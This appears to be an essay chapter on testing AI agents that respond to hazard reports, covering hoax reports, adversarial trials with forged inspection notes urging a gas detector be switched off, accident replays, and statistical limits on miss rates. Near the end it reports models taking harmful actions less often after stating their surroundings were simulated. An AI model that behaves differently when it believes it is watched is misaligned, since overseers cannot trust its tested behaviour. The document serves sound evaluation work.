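Suspicion should rarely stop an agent from protecting people. In the earlier example, where three workers separately reported an odd smell, the chance of a leak was 56%. Suppose that a single hoaxer fakes all three reports on one in 1,000 occasions when there is no leak. This doubles the chance of hearing three reports without a leak, which halves their likelihood ratio. The chance of a leak is still 39%, which is ample reason to clear the room. Once everyone is outside, the agent can look into who made the reports.

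The test should include one person posing as three, a message with an order to treat later alarms as a drill, and forged documents. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used a language model to invent convincing but false support for wrong answers, and a site could use the same method to produce a fake inspection note saying that a gas detector is faulty and should be switched off. The agent passes if no lie gets it to remove a safeguard or move people towards a hazard, and if false stops cost no more than its owners have agreed to accept. One trial should end with a true warning from somebody who has lied nine times, to which the agent should still respond by ordering an inexpensive check.

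A raised hand is easy to fake, and anyone can trap a driverless car that stops for everyone who raises one. Such a car needs a remote operator who can judge what is happening. It should never drive past a barrier just because a stranger waves it through.

### Replaying an accident

A site can also feed an agent the reports from a real accident, minute by minute, and note when it acts. The explosion at the Palmer chocolate factory suits this test because investigators established when many of the warnings were given. People in both buildings and outside had noticed the smell by 4:44 p.m., and the agent would have to sound the alarm by 4:50 to get everyone out before the explosion. The agent should receive every report in one run and only the call to the receptionist in another. Comparing the two runs would show how much the outcome depends on people contacting the agent.

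The agent may recognise a famous accident from its training data, so a replay should change the names, the product and the times. Most of the models in *TrussTutor-Bench* defended correct solutions less firmly when the problems were new than when they came from textbooks, and the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol was 19 points, though familiarity may not be the reason. The test set should also include ordinary days when similar complaints had a harmless cause, such as a smelly drain. If every replay ends in an explosion, an agent that evacuates at the first odd smell gets a perfect score.

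The replay is valid only up to the agent's first intervention. If the agent asks the custodian a question or sounds the alarm at 4:35, the record can't show what people would have done next.

### What 100 tests can prove

If an agent misses a share *p* of real problems, its chance of getting through *n* independent tests without a miss is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate compatible with *n* tests without a miss, at 95% confidence.

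| Tests without a miss | Miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of tests. A single miss in 100 tests raises the limit from 3% to 4.7%.

Whether 3% is good enough depends on how many real problems people report. The pump operator reports about four real faults a year, so an agent that missed 3% of them would miss roughly one every eight years. The British gas company Cadent traced about 69,000 reports in a year to leaks on its own network, and 3% of those is more than 2,000.

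Only tests with a real problem count towards the 100, because an agent can't miss a fault if the pump has none. Each must also have a different problem. The 216 versions of one situation show whether language or rank affects the agent, but for estimating the miss rate they are closer to one test than to 216. The result applies only to problems like the ones in the test.

Each new version of the model needs to be tested again, because an update can change how it responds to pressure. The share of correct solutions that the model confirmed under pressure rose from 70.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 98.5% with Gemini 4 Argon, but an update could just as easily lower it.

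### Trials with real operators

All of these experiments used written questions, simulated users or software tasks. None tested an agent that ran a plant or a ward, asked the people there for their hunches and acted on the answers. Burks and colleagues' robot came closer because it chose its own questions, but it asked where a target was, not whether anything felt wrong. The CONCERN software estimated nurses' worry in working hospitals without asking them anything.

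Researchers could start safely in a training simulator. Crews would work some shifts with an agent that asks, at the end of each round, what was different, and others with an agent that only takes calls. The researchers would count the hidden faults found and the needless actions caused under each arrangement. If operators normally report 80% of such faults and asking raises that to 90%, the trial would need about 200 simulated faults under each arrangement to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

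An agent may behave differently in a simulator than on a real site. When Anthropic re-created one of its incidents, its newer models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic couldn't be sure how they would behave in a real system. After simulator tests, a site could therefore give the agent real reports and record what it would do, while people keep making the decisions. The fitters' findings would show which of its choices were right. The owners could then let the agent send fitters and clear rooms by itself, and leave shutdowns to people until it has a record on those too.
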